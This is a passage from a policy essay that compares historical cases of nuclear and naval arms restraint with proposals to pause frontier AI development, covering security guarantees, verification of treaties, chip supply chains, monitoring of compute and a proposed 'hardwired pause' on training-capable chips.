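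In December 1988 Angola, Cuba and South Africa agreed that 50,000 Cuban troops would leave Angola, and the Cold War ended soon afterwards. President F. W. de Klerk gave both as reasons for giving up South Africa's nuclear weapons. The FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* adds that he had never really accepted the case for the weapons, because they were useless in border wars. The government also wanted to end the country's isolation, and it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

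Others suspect that white leaders did not want a black government to inherit the bomb. De Klerk denied this, but The National Interest's *Why South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons and Gave Up Nuclear Weapons* doubts that his security services were as indifferent to that prospect. He ordered the bombs destroyed 15 days after he released Nelson Mandela from prison, which fits both explanations.

On either explanation, the threat to South Africa had faded before it acted, so its case does not show restraint in the face of a dangerous rival. It does show that a government can voluntarily destroy finished weapons that no rival knows how to match. Anyone who claims that states never surrender an advantage would need to explain this case.

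### How a protector changes the choice

South Korea and Taiwan both depended on a country that could reward them for stopping and punish them for continuing. A security guarantee, a promise by a stronger state to defend a weaker one, makes stopping less dangerous, and the threat to withdraw help gives the weaker state more to lose by continuing. A small addition to Grace's arms race shows how the two work together.

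Suppose a rival is certain to build. A player who builds too loses 1 unit, while a player who holds back loses 10. Now add a protector with a probability g of preventing that loss if the player holds back. If the player builds instead, the protector imposes a penalty of x. Holding back has an expected loss of 10(1 − g), and building costs 1 + x, so the player does better by holding back if:

g > 0.9 − x/10

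Without a penalty, the player stops only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that its protector will save it. With a penalty of 4 units, it needs to be only 50 per cent sure. With a penalty of more than 9 units, it would stop even if it had no faith in its protector.

Nixon's withdrawal of troops made American help look less certain to South Korea. American officials found it easier to increase the penalty for pursuing a bomb than to restore South Korea's confidence in that help. In July 1975 two White House advisers pointed out that blocking the French plant would not remove South Korea's "basic incentives" to build a bomb. They added that America could not provide the long-term nuclear guarantees the South Koreans felt they needed, but the threat to stop reactor loans still worked.

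Taiwan shows why a protector also needs good information. If the protector has only an even chance of discovering a secret programme, the state faces an expected penalty of 2 units instead of 4, and needs to be 70 per cent sure of its protection instead of 50. These numbers are invented, but a state is clearly more likely to cheat if it trusts its protector less or thinks it can hide a programme.

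The four states compare as follows.

| State | The threat when it stopped | What it risked by continuing | What it relied on instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | North Korea, hostile but without the bomb | Reactor loans and good relations with America | American troops and nuclear umbrella |
| Taiwan | China, hostile and with the bomb | American support | American weapons, and the chance that America would fight |
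| Sweden | Soviet Union, hostile and with the bomb | Public support, and a greater chance of Soviet attack | Its own forces, and probably American help |
| South Africa | Much weaker than before | Continued isolation | Better relations with its neighbours and the West |

Having a protector isn't enough to make a state give up the bomb. Britain and France both built one while allied with the United States. The protector also has to be willing to use its influence. In the 1980s America wanted to stop Pakistan's programme but needed Pakistan's help against Soviet troops in Afghanistan, and it kept sending aid while Pakistan moved towards a bomb.

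### Ukraine and Libya

Ukraine, often the first example people give of a country that disarmed and regretted it, gave up weapons it had inherited rather than a programme of its own. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian soil, more than Britain, France and China had between them. Russia kept the launch codes, so Ukraine could not fire the weapons.

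Ukraine agreed to send the nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia in return for fuel for its nuclear power stations, American money, and the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994. In the memorandum, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They did not promise to defend it. Their main commitment to act was to go to the UN Security Council if somebody attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and Russia has a veto there. American negotiators deliberately called these promises assurances rather than guarantees. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

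On one reading, Ukraine's disarmament was a disastrous mistake. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine needed nuclear weapons to deter Russia. Bill Clinton, who signed the Budapest Memorandum, said in 2023 that he regretted persuading Ukraine to give them up. Russia would probably have been much more reluctant to invade if it had expected nuclear retaliation.

On the other reading, Ukraine never had a deterrent to give up. It had skilled missile engineers and might eventually have taken control of the warheads, but it had no industry to make and replace them. Trying to keep them would have set a poor new country against both Russia and the United States, and might have provoked a Russian attack in the 1990s. Defenders of the decision therefore fault the weak promise Ukraine got in return, rather than disarmament itself.

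The second reading explains more of what happened in the region. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were also part of the Soviet Union, are much smaller than Ukraine and have no nuclear weapons. They joined NATO in 2004, and Russia has not invaded them. This suggests a guarantee backed by troops can provide much of the deterrence that nuclear weapons would. But the first reading is right that a promise nobody will enforce is a poor substitute for either, and a government deciding whether to disarm would be foolish to ignore that.

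Libya had less to give up, because it was still years from a weapon when its dictator, Muammar Gaddafi, abandoned its nuclear programme in December 2003. It had bought enrichment equipment and a bomb design on the black market. Western countries restored relations with Gaddafi but did not promise to protect him. In 2011 NATO aircraft supported a rebellion against him, and the rebels killed him. NATO might have stayed out if he had had a bomb. North Korean officials have cited Libya ever since as a reason to keep their own nuclear weapons.

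The cases of Ukraine and Libya may have made restraint harder for other governments, because they showed what can happen to a country that disarms and relies on promises that fail to protect it. South Korea and Taiwan stopped their nuclear weapons programs before either example existed.

### Whether South Korea will keep holding back

North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. South Korea has still not built one, although it could probably do so quickly. Burr cites 2016 estimates of several months to a year and a half. So South Korea is now holding back while its main adversary has the bomb, which North Korea did not have when South Korea stopped in 1976.

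Most South Koreans want their country to have its own nuclear weapons. Support reached a record 80 per cent in February 2026, up from 76.2 per cent a year earlier, according to the Asan Institute's *South Koreans and Their Neighbors 2026* (2026). Other pollsters found somewhat less support. In July the East Asia Institute found 69.1 per cent in favour if the North's nuclear threat persisted, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korean support for nuclear armament nears 70% amid North Korean threat* (2026). In August Gallup Korea found 65 per cent in favour and 30 per cent against, according to The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026).

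It is unclear how many of these people would accept the costs. In a government institute's 2023 poll, support fell from 60 per cent to 36 or 37 per cent if the bomb led to sanctions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *60% of Citizens Support Nuclear Armament*. In the 2026 Asan poll, however, 63 per cent wanted the bomb even if it led to sanctions, and 52 per cent wanted it even if American troops left. The two institutes worded their questions differently, so the difference in results is weak evidence that South Koreans became much more determined in those three years.

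South Korean polls give mixed evidence about whether American protection reduces public support for nuclear weapons. In 2023 the United States and South Korea issued the Washington Declaration, which gave South Korea more say in American nuclear planning. In return, South Korea committed in writing to remain without nuclear weapons, as Perry World House's *Breaking Bad* explains. In the East Asia Institute's polls, support for a South Korean bomb fell from 69.6 per cent in 2022 to 58.5 per cent after the declaration, then rose to 71.4 per cent in 2024. If the declaration caused the fall, the effect did not last long.

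The Asan poll suggests otherwise. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of South Koreans who believed that America would use nuclear weapons to defend them rose by ten points, to 59 per cent, but support for a South Korean bomb rose too. Some people may trust America today but doubt that it will still be strong enough and willing to defend them in 20 years. In 2023, South Koreans who worried about America's relative decline were more likely to want the bomb.

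South Korea's government still refuses to build nuclear weapons. President Lee Jae-myung said in June 2026 that Japan and Taiwan would follow if South Korea armed itself, and that its export-dependent economy could not survive the resulting sanctions, according to Space War's *South Korea should not give up on North's denuclearisation*. Neither reason depends on trusting the United States. Lee is also trying to regain wartime command of South Korean forces from the United States, and says South Korea is "fully capable" of defending itself (The Korea Times' *President reaffirms push to reclaim wartime OPCON from US* (2026)).

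Pressure on this policy is growing. In August Trump unexpectedly cut back joint military exercises, which raised new doubts about American protection, according to Báo Thanh Hóa's *65% người Hàn Quốc ủng hộ sở hữu vũ khí hạt nhân*, citing the Japan Times. The main opposition party wants stronger nuclear deterrence against the North (The Korea Times' *PPP floor leader to seek ways to bolster nuclear deterrence against NK* (2026)). America might not welcome a South Korean bomb, since 71 per cent of Americans oppose one, according to The Korea Daily's *US poll on South Korea* (2026).

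Dang (2026), in *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons*, reports on an American survey suggesting that if either Japan or South Korea got nuclear weapons, support for getting them could rise quickly in the other country. Each country's restraint therefore depends partly on the other's, even though they are not enemies. South Korea has gone fifty years without a bomb, but it could still reverse that choice.

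### What each side of the AI debate can claim

Supporters of restraint can point out that states have repeatedly forgone nuclear weapons while a rival kept them. South Korea and Taiwan ended their nuclear weapons programs without waiting for North Korea or China to disarm. These cases disprove the claim that no country would hold back unless its rivals did too.

Opponents can reply that most of these states had a protector, which a leading power lacks. Nobody could promise to defend the United States against Chinese AI, or threaten to withdraw that promise if America went too fast. In the model above, g and x would both be zero for America, and it would lose 10 units instead of 1 by holding back against a rival certain to build. The United States also kept thousands of nuclear weapons while telling its allies to do without them.

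This reply is right about the United States and China, but not about everyone who builds AI. A government that binds all its laboratories by law gives them much of what America gave South Korea, which was a penalty for going ahead and protection from rivals if it held back. America's allies depend on it for defence, and often for advanced chips, so they might hold back on AI for the same reasons as Park.

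Even a leading power may have a partial substitute for a protector. Park wanted a bomb because he feared that his country would not survive without one. The United States and China already have nuclear weapons to deter an invasion, so either could fall behind in AI for a while without facing Park's problem. But those weapons would no longer offer this protection if superintelligence could destroy them before they were launched, as Aschenbrenner fears. Anyone who argues that restraint is infeasible because these countries lack a protector therefore also has to defend Aschenbrenner's claim, or show that falling behind would be unbearable for some other reason.

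South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons without a stronger ally to protect it, after the Cuban troops it feared had begun to leave under an agreement it had helped negotiate. This suggests that a great power, which also has no stronger ally, can still negotiate with its rival over threats they both fear.

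## Limits agreed between great powers in open competition

Britain, Japan and the United States had no stronger state to protect them in 1921, and neither did the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. They still agreed to limit weapons they were competing to build. Most of these limits were narrow, and the rivals often shifted their efforts to weapons the limits did not cover.

### The battleship treaty of 1922

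At conferences in The Hague in 1899 and 1907, governments passed resolutions calling limits on armaments desirable, but they kept building until the First World War. By 1921 the victors of that war were in a new naval race. According to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022), they wanted to stop mainly to save money. America was in recession, and France and Italy had war damage to repair. Many voters also thought the last arms race had helped to cause the war.

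Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington that November by offering to scrap 15 new American battleships and battlecruisers if Britain and Japan made similar sacrifices. America had already spent more than $330 million on the ships. He argued that no navy should do this alone, because "one program inevitably leads to another", according to *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921).

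The table compares the American proposal with the treaty that five countries signed in February 1922, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). In each cell, the first figure is the total tonnage allowed to each of America and Britain, and the second is Japan's.

| Type of ship | American proposal | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships and battlecruisers | 500,000 / 300,000 | 525,000 / 315,000 |
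| Aircraft carriers | 80,000 / 48,000 | 135,000 / 81,000 |
| Cruisers and destroyers | 450,000 / 270,000 | No limit on the total |
| Submarines | 90,000 / 54,000 | No limit |

The Washington Naval Treaty limited France and Italy to 175,000 tons of battleships each. With a few exceptions, it barred all its signatories from starting new battleships for ten years. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted a limit of three fifths of the American total partly because the treaty would also shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The three largest naval powers also agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

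The countries did destroy ships. Britain scrapped 20 and cancelled four more, saving about £28 million of the cancelled ships' estimated £30 million cost, according to Hansard (1926), the record of parliamentary debates. The net saving was lower because Britain built two smaller battleships instead.

By March 1923, five months before the treaty took effect, Britain had disabled 18 ships, according to Hansard (1923). America had stopped work on 11 ships and begun dismantling or breaking up seven old ones, while Japan had stopped work on two and removed the guns from five.

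The treaty had no inspectors. Each government had to tell the others when it started and finished a new battleship or carrier, and how large the ship was. Battleships take years to build in large shipyards, so a government would have struggled to hide one. Weight was easier to lie about, and Japan and Italy built cruisers well over the treaty's 10,000-ton limit.

### How the naval limits came apart

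Navies could build as many cruisers as they liked, and they competed in those instead. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to limit their number, because France and Italy refused to attend and the others could not agree on how to divide the tonnage. The 1930 London treaty capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the three largest navies. All five signatories also put off building replacement battleships until after 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

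The treaty also encouraged the navies to build aircraft carriers, because it let them convert some hulls they would otherwise have scrapped. Japan turned the *Akagi* and the *Kaga* into carriers, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Navies would probably have developed carriers anyway, but the treaty left them with unfinished hulls and spare money. Nobody tried to limit naval aircraft, and the Americans said in their proposal that such a limit was impractical because commercial aircraft were easy to adapt.

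The Washington treaty ended because Japan resented its smaller share. The National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* describes the protests that the London treaty provoked in Japan, and a nationalist shot the prime minister who had backed it. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and in December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice to leave the Washington treaty. It said that its "inferior ratio" no longer gave it security and demanded the same upper limit for everyone, according to *Full Security*, a newspaper report of its statement.

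In *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (1934), the American secretary of state regretted Japan's decision but acknowledged that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. The other powers refused Japan equality, and Japan left a further conference in protest in January 1936, according to the United Press Association's *Naval Policy*. The limits on battleships had lasted almost 15 years.

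The unequal ratio made agreement possible in 1922 because it roughly matched the existing fleets. It also gave the country with the smaller share a reason to leave once it felt stronger. An AI agreement that preserved an American lead over China could have the same weakness.

### Banning the nuclear tests that outsiders could detect

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. They had no treaty and no inspections. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union suddenly resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks.

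The negotiators disagreed about how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. Explosions in the air spread radioactive debris that other countries can collect far away. An underground explosion produces mainly a tremor, and in the early 1960s a small tremor was hard to tell from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to inspect suspicious sites on Soviet territory. By 1963 it was asking for seven inspections a year, but Khrushchev would allow only two or three because he thought inspectors would spy.

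The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled for a ban on the nuclear tests they could detect without inspectors. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. After years of deadlock over a ban on all tests, the final talks in Moscow took less than two weeks.

The treaty greatly reduced fallout, which had alarmed parents when it was found in milk and children's teeth. It did little to slow weapons development. To win over the Senate, Kennedy promised the armed forces an extensive programme of underground tests, and about three quarters of all American and Soviet tests took place underground. France and China refused to sign, and China was still testing in the atmosphere in 1980.

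The test ban is therefore good evidence that enemies can agree quickly on a limit they can verify, but it gives little reason to think they will give up something they need. The Soviet Union and the United States did stop underground testing in the early 1990s, after the Cold War. A treaty banning all tests followed in 1996, though it has never come into force.

### Why each side gave up missile defence

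In the 1960s both superpowers were developing missiles to shoot down incoming nuclear warheads. Such defenses can leave both sides worse off, even when they are meant to protect cities.

Suppose each side wants to be sure that 100 of its warheads would reach the other. Without defences, each needs 100. If both build 100 interceptors that never miss, both need 200 warheads, and they have spent a great deal for the same 100 to get through. They are also in more danger, because a side that strikes first and destroys 150 of the other's warheads on the ground can stop the remaining 50 with its interceptors. In a crisis, each side then has a reason to attack first.

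Interceptors sometimes miss, and a warhead usually costs less than the means of stopping it. So the attacker could expect to win a race between warheads and interceptors, and neither side would end up safe.

The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tried this argument on the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967. Kosygin rejected it because he thought defensive weapons were moral and offensive ones were not. Five years later his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites with 100 interceptors each. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site.

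Kosygin's refusal, like Brazil's refusal to accept inspections, did not last. His government may have changed its mind partly because America had started building a defence of its own. If so, the case gives some support to the view that a country has to race for a while to get a good agreement.

Satellites made the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty possible. Under the treaty, each side checked the other's compliance with its own "national technical means", mostly satellites, and neither was allowed to interfere with them or hide things from them. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union denied for years that it had broken the treaty, then admitted it in 1989 and took the radar down.

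### How multiple warheads escaped the limits

On the same day in May 1972, the two countries signed an interim agreement that froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. Each side could count the other's launchers in satellite images, because silos and submarines are large, but the images did not show how many warheads each missile carried.

America had already started putting several independently aimed warheads on one missile. By the mid-1970s it had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each and was equipping its submarines with 496 Poseidon missiles that carried about ten each. Together these accounted for 1,046 launchers under the agreement but roughly 6,600 warheads. The Soviet Union soon did the same with larger missiles, and American planners began to worry that those missiles could destroy American silos in a first strike.

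Verification was only part of the reason the United States and the Soviet Union failed to ban multiple warheads. In 1970 the United States offered a ban if inspectors could visit Soviet sites, a condition it knew the Soviet Union disliked. The Soviet Union offered to ban production but not testing, which would have let it catch up. A ban on test flights would have been easier to monitor from outside and might have worked before the Soviet Union had tested such missiles, but the United States was ahead and did not want to stop. Henry Kissinger, who had led the American side, later said he wished he had thought harder about what these weapons would do.

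America had begun developing missiles with multiple warheads years before the agreement, partly to overwhelm Soviet defences, so the agreement did not cause this race. But it counted launchers when it should have counted warheads. Limits on AI could repeat this mistake. If governments capped the size of training runs, for example, laboratories could put more effort into better algorithms.

### From 2002 to the end of New START

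Later treaties went further. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a class of American and Soviet weapons, although more ambitious talks in Reykjavik the year before had failed over Reagan's plans for missile defence, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*. START I, signed in 1991, cut long-range forces and let inspectors count warheads on missiles.

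In 2002 the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty because George W. Bush wanted missile defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran. The treaty had never been about those countries, and the United States had not accused Russia of cheating. The day after the withdrawal, Russia abandoned START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

After the withdrawal, both countries went on cutting their arsenals, and in 2010 they signed New START, which limited each to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. But in 2018 Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to American defences.

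New START weakened in stages. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that both governments said they were still keeping to the limits. Putin offered to keep to them for another year after the treaty ended, but Trump did not accept. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century.

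Trump wants any new nuclear arms treaty to include China, whose arsenal grew from 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). China refuses because America and Russia each have about 4,000 warheads. Russia responds that a wider treaty should also cover Britain and France.

The day after New START expired, the Kremlin said both sides wanted talks as soon as possible. In late September it was still saying that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no negotiations on limits (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump,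 Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). The next day, New START still had no agreed successor (Hilotin, 2026, *'No winners in nuclear war'*).

### What rivals have been willing to limit

Great powers have been more willing to limit how many weapons of one kind they have, or to ban one activity, than to give up an advantage that might prove decisive. The clearest example of their reluctance to give up such an advantage is from 1946, when only America had the bomb. America offered to hand nuclear technology to an international authority, but would give up its own bombs only once controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted America to destroy them first. Neither would accept a period in which the other might have the bomb and it did not, and the plan failed.

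Some cases fit this pattern badly. In 1921 America was building a fleet that could have overtaken Britain's, and it offered to scrap much of it. A working missile defence would also have been a decisive advantage, and both superpowers gave up trying to build one across their whole territory. But Congress might not have paid for the whole American fleet, and by 1972 neither superpower expected its defences to work for long. Rivals can apparently forgo a great advantage if they doubt they would ever get it.

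Limits have also tended to last while each side could check that the other was complying. The Soviet Union secretly broke the biological weapons ban, which had no inspections. Inspections under the intermediate-range missile treaty ended on schedule in 2001. America later accused Russia of starting to test a forbidden missile in the late 2000s. Russia denied this, and America left the treaty in 2019.

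The three years after Russia suspended New START are a possible exception. If Russia and the United States told the truth, they kept to the treaty's limits without inspections or data exchanges. But each could still count the other's launchers by satellite, and three years is a short time to expand an arsenal.

Being able to check compliance with a limit was not enough to preserve it. Japan left the naval treaty and America left the ABM Treaty openly and by the rules, and neither left because it had caught the other side cheating. Japan had grown tired of its lower rank. America was worried about countries outside its treaties: North Korea and Iran in 2002, and China in 2026. An agreement between America and China on AI could fail in the same way if a third country came close to the frontier, even if both had complied with it.

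## Whether AI is a harder case than nuclear weapons

The superpowers could count each other's missile silos from space. When Anthropic called in June 2026 for a way to pause AI collectively, it warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). It added that the inputs to training have many other uses, and that anyone who secretly continued during a pause could take the lead.

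These features make AI harder to restrain than nuclear weapons, but other features make it easier. Which matter more depends partly on how long the restraint has to last. A limit of a few years may be no harder to check than many nuclear limits were, but a limit of several decades looks considerably harder.

| Feature | Why AI may be harder | Why AI may be easier | Matters most for |
|---|---|---|---|
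| Commercial value | Customers pay for stronger models | Companies could keep selling the models they have | Unilateral restraint |
| Harm to the builder | Leaders may not believe in it | Losing control would hurt the country that built the AI | Unilateral restraint |
| Outside protection | Nobody can protect America or China | Both can already deter an invasion | Unilateral restraint |
| Copying | A stolen model is ready to run | A follower has less to copy once the leader stops | Conditional restraint |
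| Time from cheating to a decisive advantage | It might be only months | A follower has to catch up first | Conditional and mutual restraint |
| Number of capable actors | Companies take part as well as states | Only two countries are near the frontier | Mutual restraint |
| Visibility | Better algorithms leave little trace | Frontier training needs huge numbers of rare chips | Mutual restraint |

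### What a country gives up by stopping alone

Nuclear weapons cost a great deal and earn nothing, whereas AI companies sell what they build. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals can sometimes restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Its example is Boeing, which hid the 737 Max's limitations under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Boeing already answered to a safety regulator, so the case suggests companies will deceive inspectors if the commercial pressure is strong enough.

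Commercial value makes AI a harder case than nuclear weapons. A limit on training new frontier models would let companies keep selling their existing ones, much as Argentina and Brazil kept their reactors when they gave up nuclear explosives. But nearly every AI customer would like a better model, while most power stations have no use for bomb-grade uranium. Restraint is especially hard for a country that stops alone, because it would lose customers to its rival.

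The danger to the builder makes restraint easier for AI than for nuclear weapons. A bomb does not normally threaten the country that made it, except by provoking an enemy, as Swedish leaders feared. An AI system that escaped control could harm its developer's country first. That gives even a selfish government a reason to hold back alone, which few nuclear states had, but only if its leaders take the danger seriously.

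Opponents of a treaty also point to the lack of an outside protector. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* says that American promises of defence did far more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep allies from building the bomb, and concludes that a similar treaty would not restrain AI. The history of South Korea and Taiwan supports the first claim. The conclusion does not follow for America and China, because America and the Soviet Union limited their own weapons without a protector. The lack of a protector is a much better argument against one country holding back alone than against an agreement.

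### How fast a rival could catch up

Spies at Los Alamos saved the Soviet Union time, but it still had to build reactors and make plutonium. Someone who steals an AI model's weights has the finished product and needs only chips to run it. Ideas also leak informally, and ChinaTalk lists house parties in San Francisco as one route. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* concludes that governments should concentrate on dangerous uses of AI, because nobody can uninvent knowledge that has already spread.

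Copying is a bigger obstacle to withdrawing existing AI than to limiting new AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) says that "a determined state can always build last year's model". A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 might cost less than ten million to replicate in 2026. The paper expects a single frontier model to cost between one and three billion dollars by late 2027. An agreement that covered only frontier models would therefore need few members at first, but it could do little about abilities that were already cheap to reproduce.

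A follower also depends on having a leader to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that is six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's methods. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it gets closer, and takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. This would double the time that Amodei's plan could gain from a six-month lead. However, Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project and fitted the 81 per cent to match it, so neither figure is evidence of how much China copies. In the same model, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

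A short catch-up time also endangers an agreement. A secret AI project might be decisive if it led to systems that improved themselves, so the other side has to discover it while it can still respond, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden progress.

Gan shows how that time could shrink during a pause that both countries have agreed to:

1. Companies keep installing chips to serve their customers. In his example, compute doubles every six months.
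2. A country that decides to cheat can therefore put more compute into research than it could have when the pause began.
3. The time that the follower needs to reach the frozen frontier falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years.
4. A shorter time to respond requires more monitoring. Below 6.9 months, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one country.

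Under these assumptions, cooperation can last for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32 months, and doubling the cost makes it impossible from the start. The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a five-year pause, so it would need much cheaper monitoring or some way to stop the growth in compute. Gan assumed the payoffs, and his dates are illustrative. But the underlying problem is plausible, and a freeze on missile launchers has no close parallel to it, because the civilian activity that such a freeze permits does not add to the forbidden capability.

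### What inspectors could check

An AI agreement could start with two governments, since the leading companies are nearly all American or Chinese. Advanced AI chips also come from a far more concentrated supply chain than nuclear materials and equipment do. Uranium is found in many countries, and Libya bought enrichment equipment on the black market.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Each machine costs about $200 million, according to the campaign group PauseAI. According to an article in Mint, each one is shipped in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from a single German company, Zeiss. A few factories use these machines to make nearly all the best AI chips. Inspectors could watch those factories much more easily than search every office that has computers.

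America showed in November how it can use this concentration. The rule that restricted Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad also makes chip factories treat any chip made with 16-nanometre or more advanced technology as a controlled AI chip, unless an approved designer documents that it is not one. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for much of the world, held back some shipments, and that the rule also affects chips for phones, televisions and cars. Controls on chips can therefore take effect quickly, but they are expensive because the technology has valuable civilian uses.

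*The Closing Window* (2026) judges that governments could track new chip production much more easily than chips already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing an international agreement on AI. Seven include a register of where chips are and six would track production, but only two include measures to detect illegal trade. The others may rely on registers that smugglers have good reason to avoid.

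Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think governments could, within about a year, have ways to check where AI chips are, who uses them and for what. They designed these checks for American export controls, but say they could also help monitor an international agreement. Scientific advisers to the United Nations (2025) likewise think it is possible, now or soon, to verify where compute is and how much of it is used for training.

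A large data centre is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use. For example, 100,000 chips draw 150 megawatts if each needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. But an electricity meter cannot show whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Devices built into the chips might limit what the chips can do, but *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) reports that most such ideas are still policy proposals rather than designs that engineers could build.

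Small clusters of chips are harder to police than large ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from superintelligence, has proposed a treaty led by America and China. The treaty, written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would limit both the scale of training and dangerous research. Countries would have to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). An evader could spread a training run over many clusters within that limit. Splitting 100,000 H100s this way would take 6,250 sites, which somebody would probably notice, but splitting 1,000 would take only 63.

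Research on algorithms is the hardest thing to check. A much better training method might fit in a few pages of notes, and a government could test it on a modest number of chips. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a lasting halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well as compute, because progress in one can make up for limits on another. Nuclear agreements did not have to stop physicists from thinking of more efficient bombs, because a country could not build any bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium.

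AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies. The inspectors could read, but not change, staff messages, code and records of compute use. The article claims this would be enough to enforce detailed limits without new technology. The open letter on pacing, however, said the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to deliberately slow all frontier AI development (Fortune, 2026).

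Inspectors with that much access would probably notice a forbidden project in a laboratory they were allowed to enter. They could not inspect a secret laboratory, though, and they would learn methods that their own country could use. Brazil and Argentina accept inspectors from each other's nuclear industries through ABACC, but neither expected the other to gain a decisive advantage from what its inspectors saw. An American government trying to stop China from copying its models would find the same arrangement much harder to accept.

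### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a way to rely less on watching what people do with their chips. They call it a hardwired pause. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*:

1. Factories stop making chips that can train new frontier models.
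2. They make inference-only chips instead. Inference means running a finished model, so customers could keep using AI.
3. Governments register the existing chips that can train models, and check that nobody is using them to do so.
4. As the new chips become available, owners retire the old ones.

Some inference-only chips would have an approved model's architecture and weights built into the circuits. Companies already make chips like this, but they sell poorly because new models soon outdate them. A pause would remove that problem. It would also address the growth in compute that shortens Gan's response time, because the chips companies added would no longer be much use for training.

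How useful an inference-only chip would be for training depends heavily on its design. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and running it to make those attempts is inference. If an inference-only chip could run any model, a developer could use it for the attempts and keep a few old chips for adjusting the model's weights. A chip with fixed weights would be nearly useless for this, because the weights have to change as the model learns.

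Even an approved model can sometimes do more if it uses more compute to produce an answer. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the shift towards using more compute to run models could greatly change the effect of limits on training. The pause could therefore stop companies from training stronger models without completely freezing AI capabilities.

### Whether it could last ten years

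Holliday says the pause might last about ten years. In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an article on the same proposal, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say "a decade or more", depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They are optimistic mainly because a useful violation would have to be large. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. Training a model well beyond that one would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and the violator would have to persuade inspectors that all those chips were doing something else.

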